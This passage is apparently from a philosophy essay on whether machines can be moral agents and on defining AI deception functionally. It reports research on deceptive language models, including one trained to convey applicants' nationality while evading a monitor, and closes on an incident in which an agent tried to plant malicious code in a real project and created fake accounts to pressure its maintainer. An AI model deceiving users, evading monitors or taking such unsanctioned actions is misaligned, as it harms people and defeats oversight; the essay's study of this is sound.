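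Floridi and Sanders also distrust the vocabulary of responsibility, which they describe as soaked with anthropocentrism. People praise and blame each other for psychological, educational and religious purposes, so naturally the words do not suit machines. That poor fit is little evidence about whether a machine can be a source of evil. But people also developed "wrong" and "moral agent" to judge one another. Floridi and Sanders therefore need a reason for extending these words, and not "blame", to machines. They rely mainly on examples of agents we already treat this way.

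### Children, rescue dogs and Oedipus

Good parents tell small children that they have behaved well or badly long before the children are responsible for what they do. Floridi and Sanders conclude that parents identify their children as sources of moral action without yet holding them responsible. This is a good example of moral judgement without full blame, but parents talk this way partly because they expect the child to understand something now and more later. Floridi and Sanders list education among the purposes of praise and blame, so we could equally describe the practice as a mild, early form of holding someone responsible. The child also has wants and feelings, so the example does not show that we could judge something that has neither in the same way.

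Floridi and Sanders anticipate the reply that children are a special case because they will become responsible adults, so they also give the example of search-and-rescue dogs. These dogs save lives, and the people they find are grateful to them, although for the dogs the search is a game. Floridi and Sanders hold that we are right to identify the dogs as moral agents that may cause good or evil. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher John Sullins makes the related point that people credit a guide dog as well as its trainer. Sullins is willing to call domesticated dogs a technology because people have bred them for human ends.

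The dogs show that we can credit something with a good result without thinking it understood what was at stake, and Sullins's example shows that this need not take any credit from the people involved. It is less clear that the same applies to wrongdoing. If a rescue dog loses interest and trots away from a man lying in the snow, we will probably say it was tired or badly trained, and few of us will say it acted wrongly. The dog example therefore supports the idea of a mindless source of good more than the idea of a mindless wrongdoer, which is the idea that matters when a chatbot gives a false or dangerous answer.

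Oedipus is the most interesting case because something terrible does happen. Warned that he will kill his father and marry his mother, he leaves home to avoid it. He then kills a stranger on the road and marries the widowed queen of Thebes, not knowing they are his real parents. Floridi and Sanders say he is not responsible for this evil, although he is its only source. They think the tension between his accountability and his lack of responsibility makes the story tragic.

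They are right that we think of the killing as something Oedipus did, not just something that happened to him. But he meant to strike the stranger and to marry the queen. He did not know who they were, so he resembles the ticket clerk who read out the wrong fare rule. The story shows that people can do dreadful things without intending them *as* dreadful, which is different from acting without any intention at all. He was also probably not the only source, since his parents had left him to die as a baby and the couple who raised him let him believe he was their son.

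Floridi and Sanders use Oedipus to illustrate accountability without responsibility, but he later answers for what he has done in a way that nobody expects of HAL. He insists on finding out who killed the old king, accepts that he did it, and blinds himself.

### Censure in place of punishment

Floridi and Sanders want accountability to have practical consequences. They review the 1992 code of ethics of the ACM, a professional association for computing, and find that nearly all of its guidelines on ethical behaviour make sense for artificial agents. The one exception is the duty to improve public understanding, which they think may also be too much to ask of a human software engineer. They then propose ways of dealing with artificial agents that break the rules, based on how human offenders are treated, and note that anti-virus programs already offer something similar.

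| Human offender | Artificial agent | Infected file |
|---|---|---|
| Mild social censure | Monitoring and modification | Notification and repair |
| Isolation | Removal to a disconnected part of the network | Quarantine |
| Capital punishment | Deletion without a backup | Deletion |

They even suggest that we may need agencies to police artificial agents, just as growing societies came to need courts and prisons.

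These measures are hard to distinguish from ordinary maintenance. If a lift keeps sticking between floors, its owner can repair it, take it out of service or scrap it without supposing that the lift has done anything wrong. Floridi and Sanders themselves make a similar comparison when they write that we do not punish a machine by re-engineering it so that it no longer causes evil, any more than we punish a river by building higher banks.

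We can intervene for moral reasons without regarding the thing we act on as a moral agent. A mechanic repairs a lift because it fails to do what it is for. If the police have a program that swindles pensioners deleted, they do so because of the harm, even though the program may do exactly what its maker wanted. Perhaps this reason for intervening distinguishes the program from the lift, but it doesn't distinguish the program from a working landmine, which we also clear because of the harm.

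Brey describes a more promising difference. We can deal with a speed bump only physically, by building, altering or removing it, but we can also argue with people, and we usually try that before using force. Much human censure works by argument. We tell the offender what was wrong and hope he will act differently for that reason. A user who trains an email filter by moving emails out of the junk folder isn't arguing with it. But if a user tells a language model that its advice put a patient in danger, and the model then takes more care over other risks that the user never mentioned, the correction is closer to censure than to repair. This difference depends, however, on the model's capacity to be guided by moral considerations, a capacity that Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency do not require.

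### Whether "accountable" means more than "cause"

Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" to mean slightly more than "being a cause". An earthquake causes great harm but is not accountable, because it is not an agent. A machine is accountable if it causes the harm and also interacts with its surroundings, can change state by itself and can learn. These facts may help an engineer prevent the next accident, but they do not explain why the machine, unlike the earthquake, would owe anyone an account of what it did.

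Accountability normally involves owing somebody an explanation. The treasurer of a tennis club is accountable to its members for their money. If £200 goes missing, she has to explain what happened, even if a burglar took it and she did nothing wrong. Stahl finds the same idea in the word "responsibility", which he traces to "response" and explains as a duty to answer to somebody for something. Usually an authority also decides the matter by applying a law or moral standard. Floridi and Sanders's definition specifies who is accountable and for what, but not to whom.

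Other philosophers tend to use "accountability" and "responsibility" in nearly the same sense, or to make accountability the more demanding of the two. Himma treats accountability and moral responsibility as equivalent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that responsibility sometimes overlaps with accountability. For Brey, accountability is a kind of responsibility that also requires a community with shared moral standards that people can appeal to when they praise or blame someone. His view therefore implies that everyone who is accountable is responsible, whereas Floridi and Sanders hold the converse.

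This makes it easy to cite Floridi and Sanders for the view that machines are morally responsible, which they deny. Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, agrees with them that ascriptions of "responsibility and accountability" depend on the level of abstraction, but this blurs the distinction between the two, which is essential to their view. Brey lists Stahl's paper as a defence of the view that intelligent machines can be moral agents, although Stahl concludes that computers in their current form are not.

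A machine might become accountable in the ordinary sense. Brey suggests that developers could program an artificial agent to explain the moral reasoning behind its decisions and to accept users' comments on it, and he thinks this could count as a kind of accountability. Language models already give reasons when asked. But the reasons a model gives need not be the ones that produced its answer, and a treasurer who made up a plausible story about missing money would not have accounted for it. Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is accurate without deciding whether the model has a mind.

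### Keeping the word "agency" for human beings

If calling machines accountable adds so little, it may be better not to call them agents at all. Fritz, Brandt, Gimpel and Bayer (2020) argue for this in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, which criticises Floridi along with Johnson and another philosopher of technology, Peter-Paul Verbeek. All three, they argue, tend to build the behaviour of computers into their idea of moral agency, despite the differences between them. (Johnson denies that computers are moral agents but still treats them as moral entities.)

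Fritz and colleagues accept that what a computer does has moral significance, and that it can be hard to trace when a learning system is opaque and many people have helped to supply and use it. They think we understand such cases better if we distinguish the kinds of entity, causation and relationship involved, and apply "agent" and "agency" only to human beings. They see this as the only way to do justice both to human responsibility and to the machine's causal role.

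This is sound advice about describing accidents. An investigator who writes that "the system decided" has skipped the questions of who chose the training data, who tested the result and who put it to use. But Floridi and Sanders could ask these questions too, since one accountable source does not exclude others. The claim that *only* a restriction to human beings will do also seems too strong, since we can distinguish a dog's contribution from its trainer's while calling both agents. Still, there is a practical risk that people who have found an accountable machine will stop looking for the human beings responsible. Floridi and Sanders give some grounds for this worry, because they count it as an advantage of their view that it can stop the regress of looking for a responsible individual.

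### Judging by appearances

Several philosophers have tried to keep machines within moral discussion without accepting that they are moral agents in Floridi and Sanders's sense. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, shares Floridi and Sanders's wish to avoid questions about what a machine really thinks or feels. But he notes that people who perceive another being as a moral agent ordinarily also hold it responsible, so separating agency from responsibility goes against everyday practice. He also thinks that Floridi and Sanders, like their opponents, wrongly assume that we have full access to reality, though they describe it in terms of system states instead of mental states.

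Coeckelbergh proposes that we go by how a machine appears to us. He argues that we have only appearances to go by with other people too, since even a court can't look into the accused's mind and has to imagine the crime from the evidence. If a robot appears to have free will and the other capacities we associate with human moral agents, he thinks we should ascribe "virtual" agency and "virtual" responsibility to it, to the extent that it appears to have those capacities. Virtual blame and punishment would then be appropriate, and the robot would only have to look unhappy. He has doubts about the punishment, which might satisfy people's desire for revenge without hurting anyone but which he suspects would make society less humane.

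Coeckelbergh thinks some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others, but it is hard to say why if appearances are all that matter. When a jury learns that a man was sleepwalking, it changes its verdict because sleepwalking is evidence about what he was aware of. The jury uses appearances to try to find out about his mind, even if it does so badly.

Relying on appearances also gives designers a great deal of power because, as Coeckelbergh says, they can give a robot whatever mask they like. If two companies use the same program and only one gives it a face and an apologetic voice, customers may see only that version as responsible. In 2009 he thought no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent, and that until one did, we should blame users and designers when things went wrong. Language models now produce fluent discussions of moral problems and apologies for their errors,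 so some people may think his condition has been met. It would be strange if designers became less open to blame at that point, because designers can build a more convincing machine just as carelessly. Coeckelbergh allows that a robot may appear to share responsibility with human beings, but appearances are a poor guide to each party's share when customers see only the chatbot.

### Responsibility for a limited purpose

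Floridi and Sanders regard some machines as moral agents that cannot be responsible, whereas Stahl thinks there may be good reasons to hold computers responsible even though they are not moral agents. In his 2004 paper, he argues that computers are not moral agents because they do not grasp what their data mean. To judge someone who pushes an old lady off the pavement, we need to know whether he was saving her from a reckless skater or trying to kill her, and no list of rules specifies in advance which of the countless facts about the scene are relevant. Language models can now discuss such a case in detail, which makes this argument less convincing, but his proposal about responsibility does not depend on it.

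That proposal starts from the purpose of responsibility. Stahl describes responsibility as a social practice in which people connect a subject, such as a person, with an object, such as a loss of data, to attach rewards or punishments and so improve the state of affairs. We require the subject to be free, informed and capable of fear because threats would not work otherwise. Computers do not meet these conditions, but ascribing something like responsibility to them might still achieve the same social purpose. Stahl calls this "quasi-responsibility", using a new word to avoid confusion because the notion leaves out much of what people usually mean by responsibility.

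Stahl's main example is the software a multinational company uses to plan its resources. Such a system may contain centuries of programmers' work, and may affect people's jobs and income in ways that nobody can trace to an individual. If people held the system quasi-responsible for the damage, they might refuse to use it, or a court might forbid its use. These sanctions would ultimately affect shareholders, managers, users and the vendor. Stahl accepts this, and insists that quasi-responsibility must not excuse people. He expects it to make further ascriptions of responsibility easier, and to give people the additional duty of preparing such systems to be held quasi-responsible.

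An advantage of this account is that nobody has to pretend the software deserves its punishment. The ban is a way to change what people do, like a ban on a dangerous drug. But Stahl lets the people involved decide what counts as socially useful, and some of them may find it useful to blame the computer. A company could declare its planning system quasi-responsible, switch it off and announce that it had dealt with the matter, while the manager who ignored the warnings kept his job. Stahl says this should not happen, but his definition does not prevent it. He also leaves open whether the subject is the hardware, the software or some combination of the two. A court would have to settle that question before it could ban a language model that runs as thousands of copies and that the developer replaces every few months.

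Ascribing quasi-responsibility to a machine also doesn't settle whether it did wrong. People first have to decide that a result is undesirable, and the ascription then helps them do something about it. Quasi-responsibility can therefore replace blaming the machine, but not the judgement that its conduct was wrong.

### Artefacts as moral factors

Brey thinks the best concepts highlight what matters without hiding anything else that matters. Calling artefacts moral agents highlights their influence on what people do, but in his view it hides the special place of deliberation and responsibility in human action. He therefore suggests the term "moral factor" for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour, including people, animals, organisations and artefacts.

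A factor is positive if it helps people to keep to a moral principle and negative if it helps to violate one. It is intentional if somebody meant it to have that effect and accidental otherwise. A speed bump that slows cars down outside a school is an intentional positive factor, and a pothole that slows them down just as much is an accidental one. Oil on the road is a negative factor, and an intentional one if somebody poured it there to cause a crash. "Intentional" and "accidental" refer here to the intentions of the people who design or use the artefact, so applying these labels doesn't require a view about whether the artefact has intentions of its own.

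Brey wants to use this vocabulary in what he calls structural ethics, the study of how to evaluate and improve whole arrangements of people and things. To find out whether a system of security cameras protects privacy, for example, we would have to look at the software, the training of the operators, the rules they follow and who can enter the room with the screens. We could then assign responsibility for the result, but only to humans.

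This is more useful than a search for the one accountable source, because it directs attention to everything that someone could change. It also does not imply that the machine has taken over anybody's responsibility. However, a factor can only contribute to a bad outcome. A pothole and a chatbot may both be negative factors. Brey can say that the chatbot contributed more, or in a more complicated way, but he cannot say on this basis that it did something it ought not to have done.

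Brey assumes that some more sophisticated machines will become capable of moral deliberation. He thinks we can already expect them to keep to moral standards, but doubts that they can be responsible, since they lack free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain. Floridi and Sanders would drop responsibility from the definition of a moral agent so as to include such machines. Brey would keep the definition and call them "quasi-moral agents". For a machine that can deliberate about right and wrong, this disagreement is largely about which name to use, since both sides would assess its conduct and neither would blame it. They disagree more seriously about the email filter that learns its user's preferences. Floridi and Sanders count it as a moral agent, but Brey counts it as only a moral factor because it does not deliberate.

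## Deception defined without an intention to deceive

An email filter that hides a message about a cancer test has failed its user, but few people would say that it deceived her. Deception seems to require an aim as well as an effect, and the usual definition requires that aim to be an intention. This makes deception the hardest case for an account of wrongdoing that is neutral about mental states. Researchers now often accuse language models of deception.

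### The usual definition and the first behavioural one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes a dictionary that defines lying as "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive". A lie deceives nobody if nobody believes it, and people can also deceive without lying. For example, a seller who lays a rug over a rotten floorboard may deceive the buyer without saying anything.

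James Mahon, who wrote that entry, has elsewhere rejected six definitions of deceiving in favour of a modified version of one of them. On his definition, deceiving is always intentional. The deceived person must acquire or keep a false belief, partly through their own agency, and the deceiver must know or truly believe that it is false. The ticket clerk who read out a mistaken fare rule deceived nobody in this sense, because the clerk believed the rule. Whether Air Canada's chatbot deceived Moffatt likewise depends on what it knew and intended, so nobody can answer that question without taking a position on its mental states.

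In 2023, Peter Park and colleagues proposed a definition of deception that does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes it as covering any system that systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Park and colleagues left out the requirement because they wanted to group together behaviour that creates similar risks, from bluffing in strategy games to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. But "in pursuit of" implies a goal, so the phrase needs some other meaning if the system may have none.

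### A gain for the sender

Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, replace the pursuit of an outcome with a gain. In their model, a sender gives a signal, such as a sentence, to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
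3. What the receiver believes conflicts with what the sender believes.

Chen and colleagues present this as a definition by causal effects that does not attribute intentions to the model. But it still refers to the sender's belief, and it compares the receiver's belief with that belief rather than with the facts, so the receiver's belief may be true. Suppose an airline's files wrongly state that it never reduces fares after travel. A chatbot that can read those files tells a customer that the airline does reduce them, and she buys a ticket. The chatbot is like Alfred, who gave his wife the cure believing it was poison. On this definition it has deceived her, although she now knows the correct rule. Mahon would say that it had at most tried to deceive her. His requirement of a false belief better suits a mind-independent account, which starts from what happens to the patient.

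Chen and colleagues reject defining deception as stating something false. That definition might seem simpler because it avoids beliefs altogether, but it leaves out misleading truths and makes it hard to separate deception from hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but unfounded statements. Misleading truths can be common. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes a computer game character that steers players, who are simulated by language models, away from what they want. In 95.8 per cent of its successful deceptions, the character used true statements and selective framing.

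### Ward's three conditions

For their own definition, Starace and colleagues turn to Francis Ward and colleagues (2023), whose approach they call behavioural rather than mentalistic. As they quote it, S deceives T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

A mind-independent account cannot use "intentionally" and "believe" in their ordinary senses, so Ward and colleagues redefine them. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy, or way of behaving, over another. To test this, we suppose the outcome will happen anyway. If another policy would then be just as good for the agent, it chose the original one for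 the sake of the outcome.

Suppose an airline uses one system to answer questions about fares and to process claims. The system tells customers that they can apply for the reduced fare after travelling, then rejects their applications because they were submitted after travel. Comparing its answers with its decisions shows that it does not act as though its own answer were true. To test for intention, engineers could arrange for a customer to buy a ticket whatever the system tells him. If the system would then give the correct rule just as readily, the sale explains the false answer. Neither test requires finding out whether the system has thoughts.

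Starace and colleagues apply the intention test to a system's design, and count an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. That reason is the designer's, and testing it is a sensible way to judge a program that somebody built to bluff at poker. But they also emphasise that models have misled people when nobody designed them to. For those models, the test has to apply to the trained system's policy.

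Not believing φ is also different from knowing that φ is false. A salesman who has no idea whether a roof leaks may say that it doesn't in order to sell the house. If the roof does leak, he meets Ward's conditions but not Mahon's. When Starace and colleagues restate the conditions for algorithms, they add that the algorithm would behave differently if φ were true. This would excuse a machine as ignorant as the salesman. Ward's wider conditions seem closer to what we object to, because the buyer was relying on the salesman to have some grounds for what he said.

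### Signals that exist because they mislead

Biologists describe deception in creatures that few people think have intentions. Females of some firefly species imitate the flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. The philosopher Brian Skyrms analysed such cases with a simple game, which *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* explains. In the game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, a receiver sees only the signal and acts, and each gets a reward that depends on the state and the action. On Skyrms's view, deception requires only that the sender benefit from a misleading signal.

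Manolo Martínez objected in 2019 that this definition counts some fully cooperative signals as deceptive. Suppose a group of monkeys has a single alarm call, and there is a 15 per cent chance of a leopard and a 5 per cent chance of an eagle, but never both. A monkey sees an eagle and calls. For the others, the chance of a leopard rises from 15 to 75 per cent (15 out of 20), although there is no leopard. If a signal misleads whenever it makes something false more probable, the call misleads. The caller benefits because its companions survive, so the call counts as deceptive even though it helps the whole group.

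Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, instead define a deceptive state as one whose function is to cause misinformation. In biology, a trait's function is roughly the effect that explains why natural selection kept it. The firefly's flash survived because it fooled males. The alarm call survived because it warned the group, so any misinformation about leopards is a side effect. In *Deception as Mimicry*, they add that game theory has encouraged philosophers to focus too much on the signal itself.

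Krstić (2024), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, extends the idea to people. Philosophers had relied on intention to distinguish deception from accident, and Krstić argues that function can do this just as well. A shopkeeper might tell every customer "that's our last one" because the previous owner always did, without ever having thought about why. The phrase has survived because customers who believe it buy at once, so their false belief about the stock is not an accident.

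*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes an experiment in which training produced this kind of deception in a machine. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the loan decisions. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language. Smith and colleagues doubt that this was strategic, since the model may have acquired only a reflex. On a functional account, the critical wording is deceptive either way, because it became common by conveying the applicant's nationality without alerting the monitor.

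### What a model gains

The firefly gets a meal, but what a language model gains from a customer's mistake is less clear. Chen and colleagues count any gain, direct or indirect, short-term or long-term, including continued use and good evaluations. By such a broad standard, nearly any answer that users like would benefit the model.

The gain might be reward, the score that training uses to adjust a model's weights. If a customer is pleased with a false answer and rates it highly, training on that rating makes similar answers more common. This is the closest parallel to natural selection, although a model with frozen weights receives no reward while it talks to customers. The gain might instead be success at an assigned goal. A false answer about refunds helps if the goal is to sell tickets, but not if it is to inform customers. A third possibility is the deployer's profit. Air Canada received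 two full fares from Moffatt, but a company can also profit from an innocent mistake.

If function is what matters, we can ask whether the system gives such answers because they mislead people, and we do not have to pick one of these for every case. Training on ratings could bring this about, and so could an airline that tried ten versions of its chatbot and kept the one that sold the most tickets, without asking why. If that version sold the most because it misled customers, it would be in use because it misled them, even though neither the model nor anyone at the airline need have intended this. Consumer law, too, can treat a statement as deceptive because of its likely effect on customers. An instruction to maximise sales involves no history of selection, but in that case Ward's test for intention can show whether the sale explains the answer.

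Functional deception means systematically causing false beliefs in a way that serves the sender's goal or function, regardless of what the sender intends.

### One false answer, four explanations

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that he can claim the reduced fare after travelling, and this is false. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Honest error.** The airline's file is out of date, and the chatbot repeats it.
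- **Fabrication.** The chatbot has no information about the rule and produces a plausible one.
- **Flattery.** It has the correct rule, but the customer said he was sure he could claim later, and it agrees with him.
- **Strategic misleading.** It has the correct rule and an instruction to sell tickets, and it gives the false answer to customers who would otherwise not buy.

| | Park and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ward and colleagues, read functionally |
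|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | No | No |
| Fabrication | Only if systematic and in pursuit of something | Only if it recurs because it pays | Only if it serves to influence the customer |
| Flattery | Yes | Yes | Only if it serves to influence the customer |
| Strategic misleading | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under Mahon's definition, honest error and fabrication are not deception, whoever the speaker is. We can't say whether the other two cases are deception until we know whether the chatbot has intentions.

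Fabrication is the most difficult case. When an invented rule wins a sale by luck, Chen and colleagues do not count it as deception. They look for three signs that fabrication has become deception: the false statement is more likely when it is useful, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what people believe and do. They apply the same standard to what some philosophers call "bullshit", speech that is indifferent to the truth, which becomes deception only when the false belief is reliably connected to the gain.

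Smith and colleagues accept that flattery can be deceptive in a broad sense but set it aside because developers can measure it and train it away. A strategic deceiver might notice the measurements and try to defeat them. This difference gives safety researchers a good reason to treat the two separately, but it matters little to a customer who was misled into buying the wrong ticket.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

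Shkolnikov starts with a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it admits this. A quarter of the time it trades and keeps quiet, which looks like deceit. But whether silence would mislead anyone has no effect on whether the machine keeps quiet. Shkolnikov describes four mistakes researchers can make when inferring a deceptive mechanism from a deceptive-looking output, and tests for them in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

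A model's later report of a decision is poor evidence that it had made one. When Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", no choice yet existed, because every run was in exactly the same state. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice, that option received about 99.9 per cent of the probability. So if a chatbot says, when challenged, that it knew the real fare rule all along, that is poor evidence that it did.

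Researchers can also mistake a chance result of sampling for a preference. Shkolnikov showed the models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. Under the usual sampling rules, the false answer was possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one reply in five was false, and some of these false replies occurred even though the true answer was more probable.

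Even a real preference for a false answer may have nothing to do with misleading anyone. To test for this, Shkolnikov used a simulated trader called Alpha, which has received an inside tip and must report to a manager called Amy, who already knows about the tip in only some versions. With no money at stake in the answer, the models favoured concealment more when Amy did not know and so could be misled. The size of the difference depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 percentage points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, but only 8 and 1 with negative wording.

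Finally, a strategy can be functionally deceptive without having originated in the model. Giving Alpha an explicit tactic of concealment raised the models' preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving Alpha only a goal and circumstances in which concealment would help. Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment has yet shown a deceptive objective to be a model's own. Agency in Shkolnikov's sense requires the system to have an objective of its own. Functional deception does not, so a firefly's flash can be deceptive even though the firefly did not invent it.

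The other distinctions apply to the false answer about fares. Testers can correct the airline's file and see whether the answer changes. A change would suggest an honest error. They can compare the probabilities of the true and false answers, remove the customer's remark that he is sure he can claim later, and vary whether a sale depends on the reply. They can also vary whether the customer already has the correct page open. If the false answer becomes less likely when he has the page open and can't be fooled, then its capacity to mislead him is part of the reason the system gives it.

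### Two attempts at measurement

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measured deception by its effect on the listener. They had language models talk to each other in four settings: a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two parties dividing a set of items. The speaker knew the facts, and the listener had no reason to be suspicious. Another model estimated what the listener believed.

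Their measure, belief misalignment, is the change in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth, divided by the number of things the speaker said. Suppose a house has neither a garage nor a garden, and the buyer begins by giving each a 50 per cent chance. The buyer's beliefs are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 away from the truth. After two remarks from the seller, the buyer puts the chances at 90 and 70 per cent, so the distance is 1.6. The change is 0.6, or 0.3 per remark. (The published scores rescale this to run from 0 to 1.)

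Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings, higher than any of the four other measures. A count of the remarks that a judging model classified as deceptive had a correlation of 0.672. The study's best-known result is that eight models deceived in about 26 per cent of turns without being instructed to. That figure matches the average of this count, not of belief misalignment.

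Training models to follow instructions had mixed effects on belief misalignment. For Llama-3.1-70B, it raised misalignment from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition task. Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a smaller model to mislead less. It scored 0.11 in the house task, compared with 0.49 for its instruction-trained counterpart. They report no significant loss of performance, although the task score was 0.40 instead of 0.53.

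Belief misalignment suits a mind-independent account in that it concerns the effect on the listener, but it does not show what caused that effect. A seller who misread the description of the house would get the same score as one who exaggerated to secure a visit. The seller's prompt included the goal of getting the buyer to visit, so functional deception is a plausible explanation. To confirm it, the researchers would have to check whether the seller became more accurate once the visit was certain.

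In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) studied deception without giving models a goal that would lead them to deceive. They gave 16 models lists of who could contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through the chain. In one example, Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice. Lucy cannot reach Alice because Brandon cannot contact Anna. The lists involved between 3 and 80 people, with 1,000 questions for each question type and list length.

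The researchers calculated two scores. The "deceptive intention" score compares accuracy on complete and broken chains. If a model correctly answers "yes" for 90 per cent of complete chains and "no" for 60 per cent of broken ones, the score is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. A positive score means that the model tends to supply missing links, and a negative score means that it tends to overlook real ones. Reversed questions cancel out any general bias towards answering "yes". The "deceptive behavior" score is the probability that a model gets a long broken chain wrong but then correctly answers a shorter question about the same gap.

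Both scores generally rose with the length of the list. Stronger models such as Gemini-2.5-pro began to behave deceptively when the list reached about 20 people, and the weaker phi-4 did so at 5. The two scores correlated above 0.69 across models. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone can establish deception, but they regard high values of both as strong evidence of it.

This seems too generous. Someone who skims a list of 40 names may easily miss a gap, then notice it when asked about only a few of them. Shkolnikov makes a similar objection and adds that Wu and colleagues never show what the model gains from the wrong answer. Without a gain, or some other reason to think the errors occur because they mislead, this is not functional deception. Another experiment comes closer to showing functional deception, because the two models tested were more likely to supply missing links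 when the user mentioned a strong intuition that a path existed. That looks like flattery, but the "deceptive behavior" score hardly changed.

### The lesson from ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) think that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals its developers do not share, risks repeating a mistake from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers thought they were teaching apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace later went through recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

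Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find the same faults in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, too few hypotheses and control conditions, unclear theory, and descriptions of mental states that go beyond the evidence. The popular anecdote that GPT-4 pretended to be blind to get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA leaves out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues also ask what a frightening story adds to a result. A model given conflicting instructions about shutting itself down may waver between them, but so may a model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better.

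Shkolnikov answers some of this by varying what Amy knows while keeping the rest of the story the same, measuring preferences before sampling, and reporting which manipulations failed their checks. Smith and colleagues supply some of the missing theory by asking how a model's behaviour would change if its listener believed something else. Role play is still a problem for both, because Alpha is a character in a story, and a model that continues the story may only be doing what it was asked to do. A character would mislead a real customer just as badly, but an experiment in which every listener is fictional cannot show how often that would happen.

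A functional definition is also a reasonable response to the complaint about mental language, if researchers keep to it. Wu and colleagues depart from it when they call a difference between two error rates "deceptive intention".

### What makes deception wrong

A reliable test for functional deception would not show that the deception was wrong, since fireflies deceive and do nothing wrong. When one person deceives another, we might object that the deception harms the listener, breaks an assurance, or treats the listener as a means to someone else's end.

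Harm does not depend on the speaker's mind. Moffatt lost money and the chance to make an informed choice. Starace and colleagues treat the second kind of loss as a violation of autonomy, as when legislators vote for an amendment without knowing which company it will benefit. But an honest error can cause both kinds of loss, so harm explains why false answers are bad but not why deceptive ones are worse. Part of the answer may be that honest errors about fares will sometimes favour the customer, whereas answers that persist because they mislead will tend to favour whoever benefits from misleading the customer. This makes functional deception more dangerous, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with deceiving a customer who ends up enjoying the trip.

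An assurance invites someone to rely on what we tell them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists whether lies always breach trust as a disputed question, but many clearly do, and a person can break an assurance without meaning to deceive, for example by promising to feed a neighbour's cat and then forgetting. The objection that a falsehood breaks an assurance therefore applies even without an intention to deceive, but it does require somebody who can owe the listener something. Air Canada invited customers to rely on its website, so the false answer broke the airline's assurance. For the chatbot to have broken an assurance of its own, it would have to be able to have duties, and so to be guided by moral considerations. The objection also applies to honest errors, since the clerk with the faulty sheet broke the airline's assurance too.

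The idea that deceivers use people as means, which many philosophers trace to Kant, best explains the case of the customer who enjoys the trip. He reasons sensibly from a false premise, so his reasoning serves someone else's purpose. In a functional version of this idea, a chatbot that gives the false answer because customers will reason from it to a purchase exploits their reasoning, whether or not it intends anything. However, people resent being used largely because the other person was willing to use them, and a system without intentions has no such willingness.

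In Scanlon's terms, that willingness is part of the act's meaning, and so bears on blame. Whether the act is permissible depends on a requirement not to mislead people or exploit their mistakes. If a system can follow such a requirement, it might violate it without intending to deceive, and its answer would then be wrong for a reason that doesn't apply to an honest error. If the system can't, only the people who built it, or who kept it because it sold tickets, can have wronged the customer in this way.

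## One incident judged by each account

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well language models could break into computer networks. During one test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and made fake user accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The model showed every outward sign of having a plan but nobody lost anything, whereas Moffatt lost money to a chatbot that showed no sign of a plan. Accounts of wrongdoing that start from the damage may well judge this incident differently from those that start from the agent.

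### What happened in the test

The models worked as agents, carrying out a series of steps without a person approving each one. Their task was to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the most they could do. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and 17 of these came from Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

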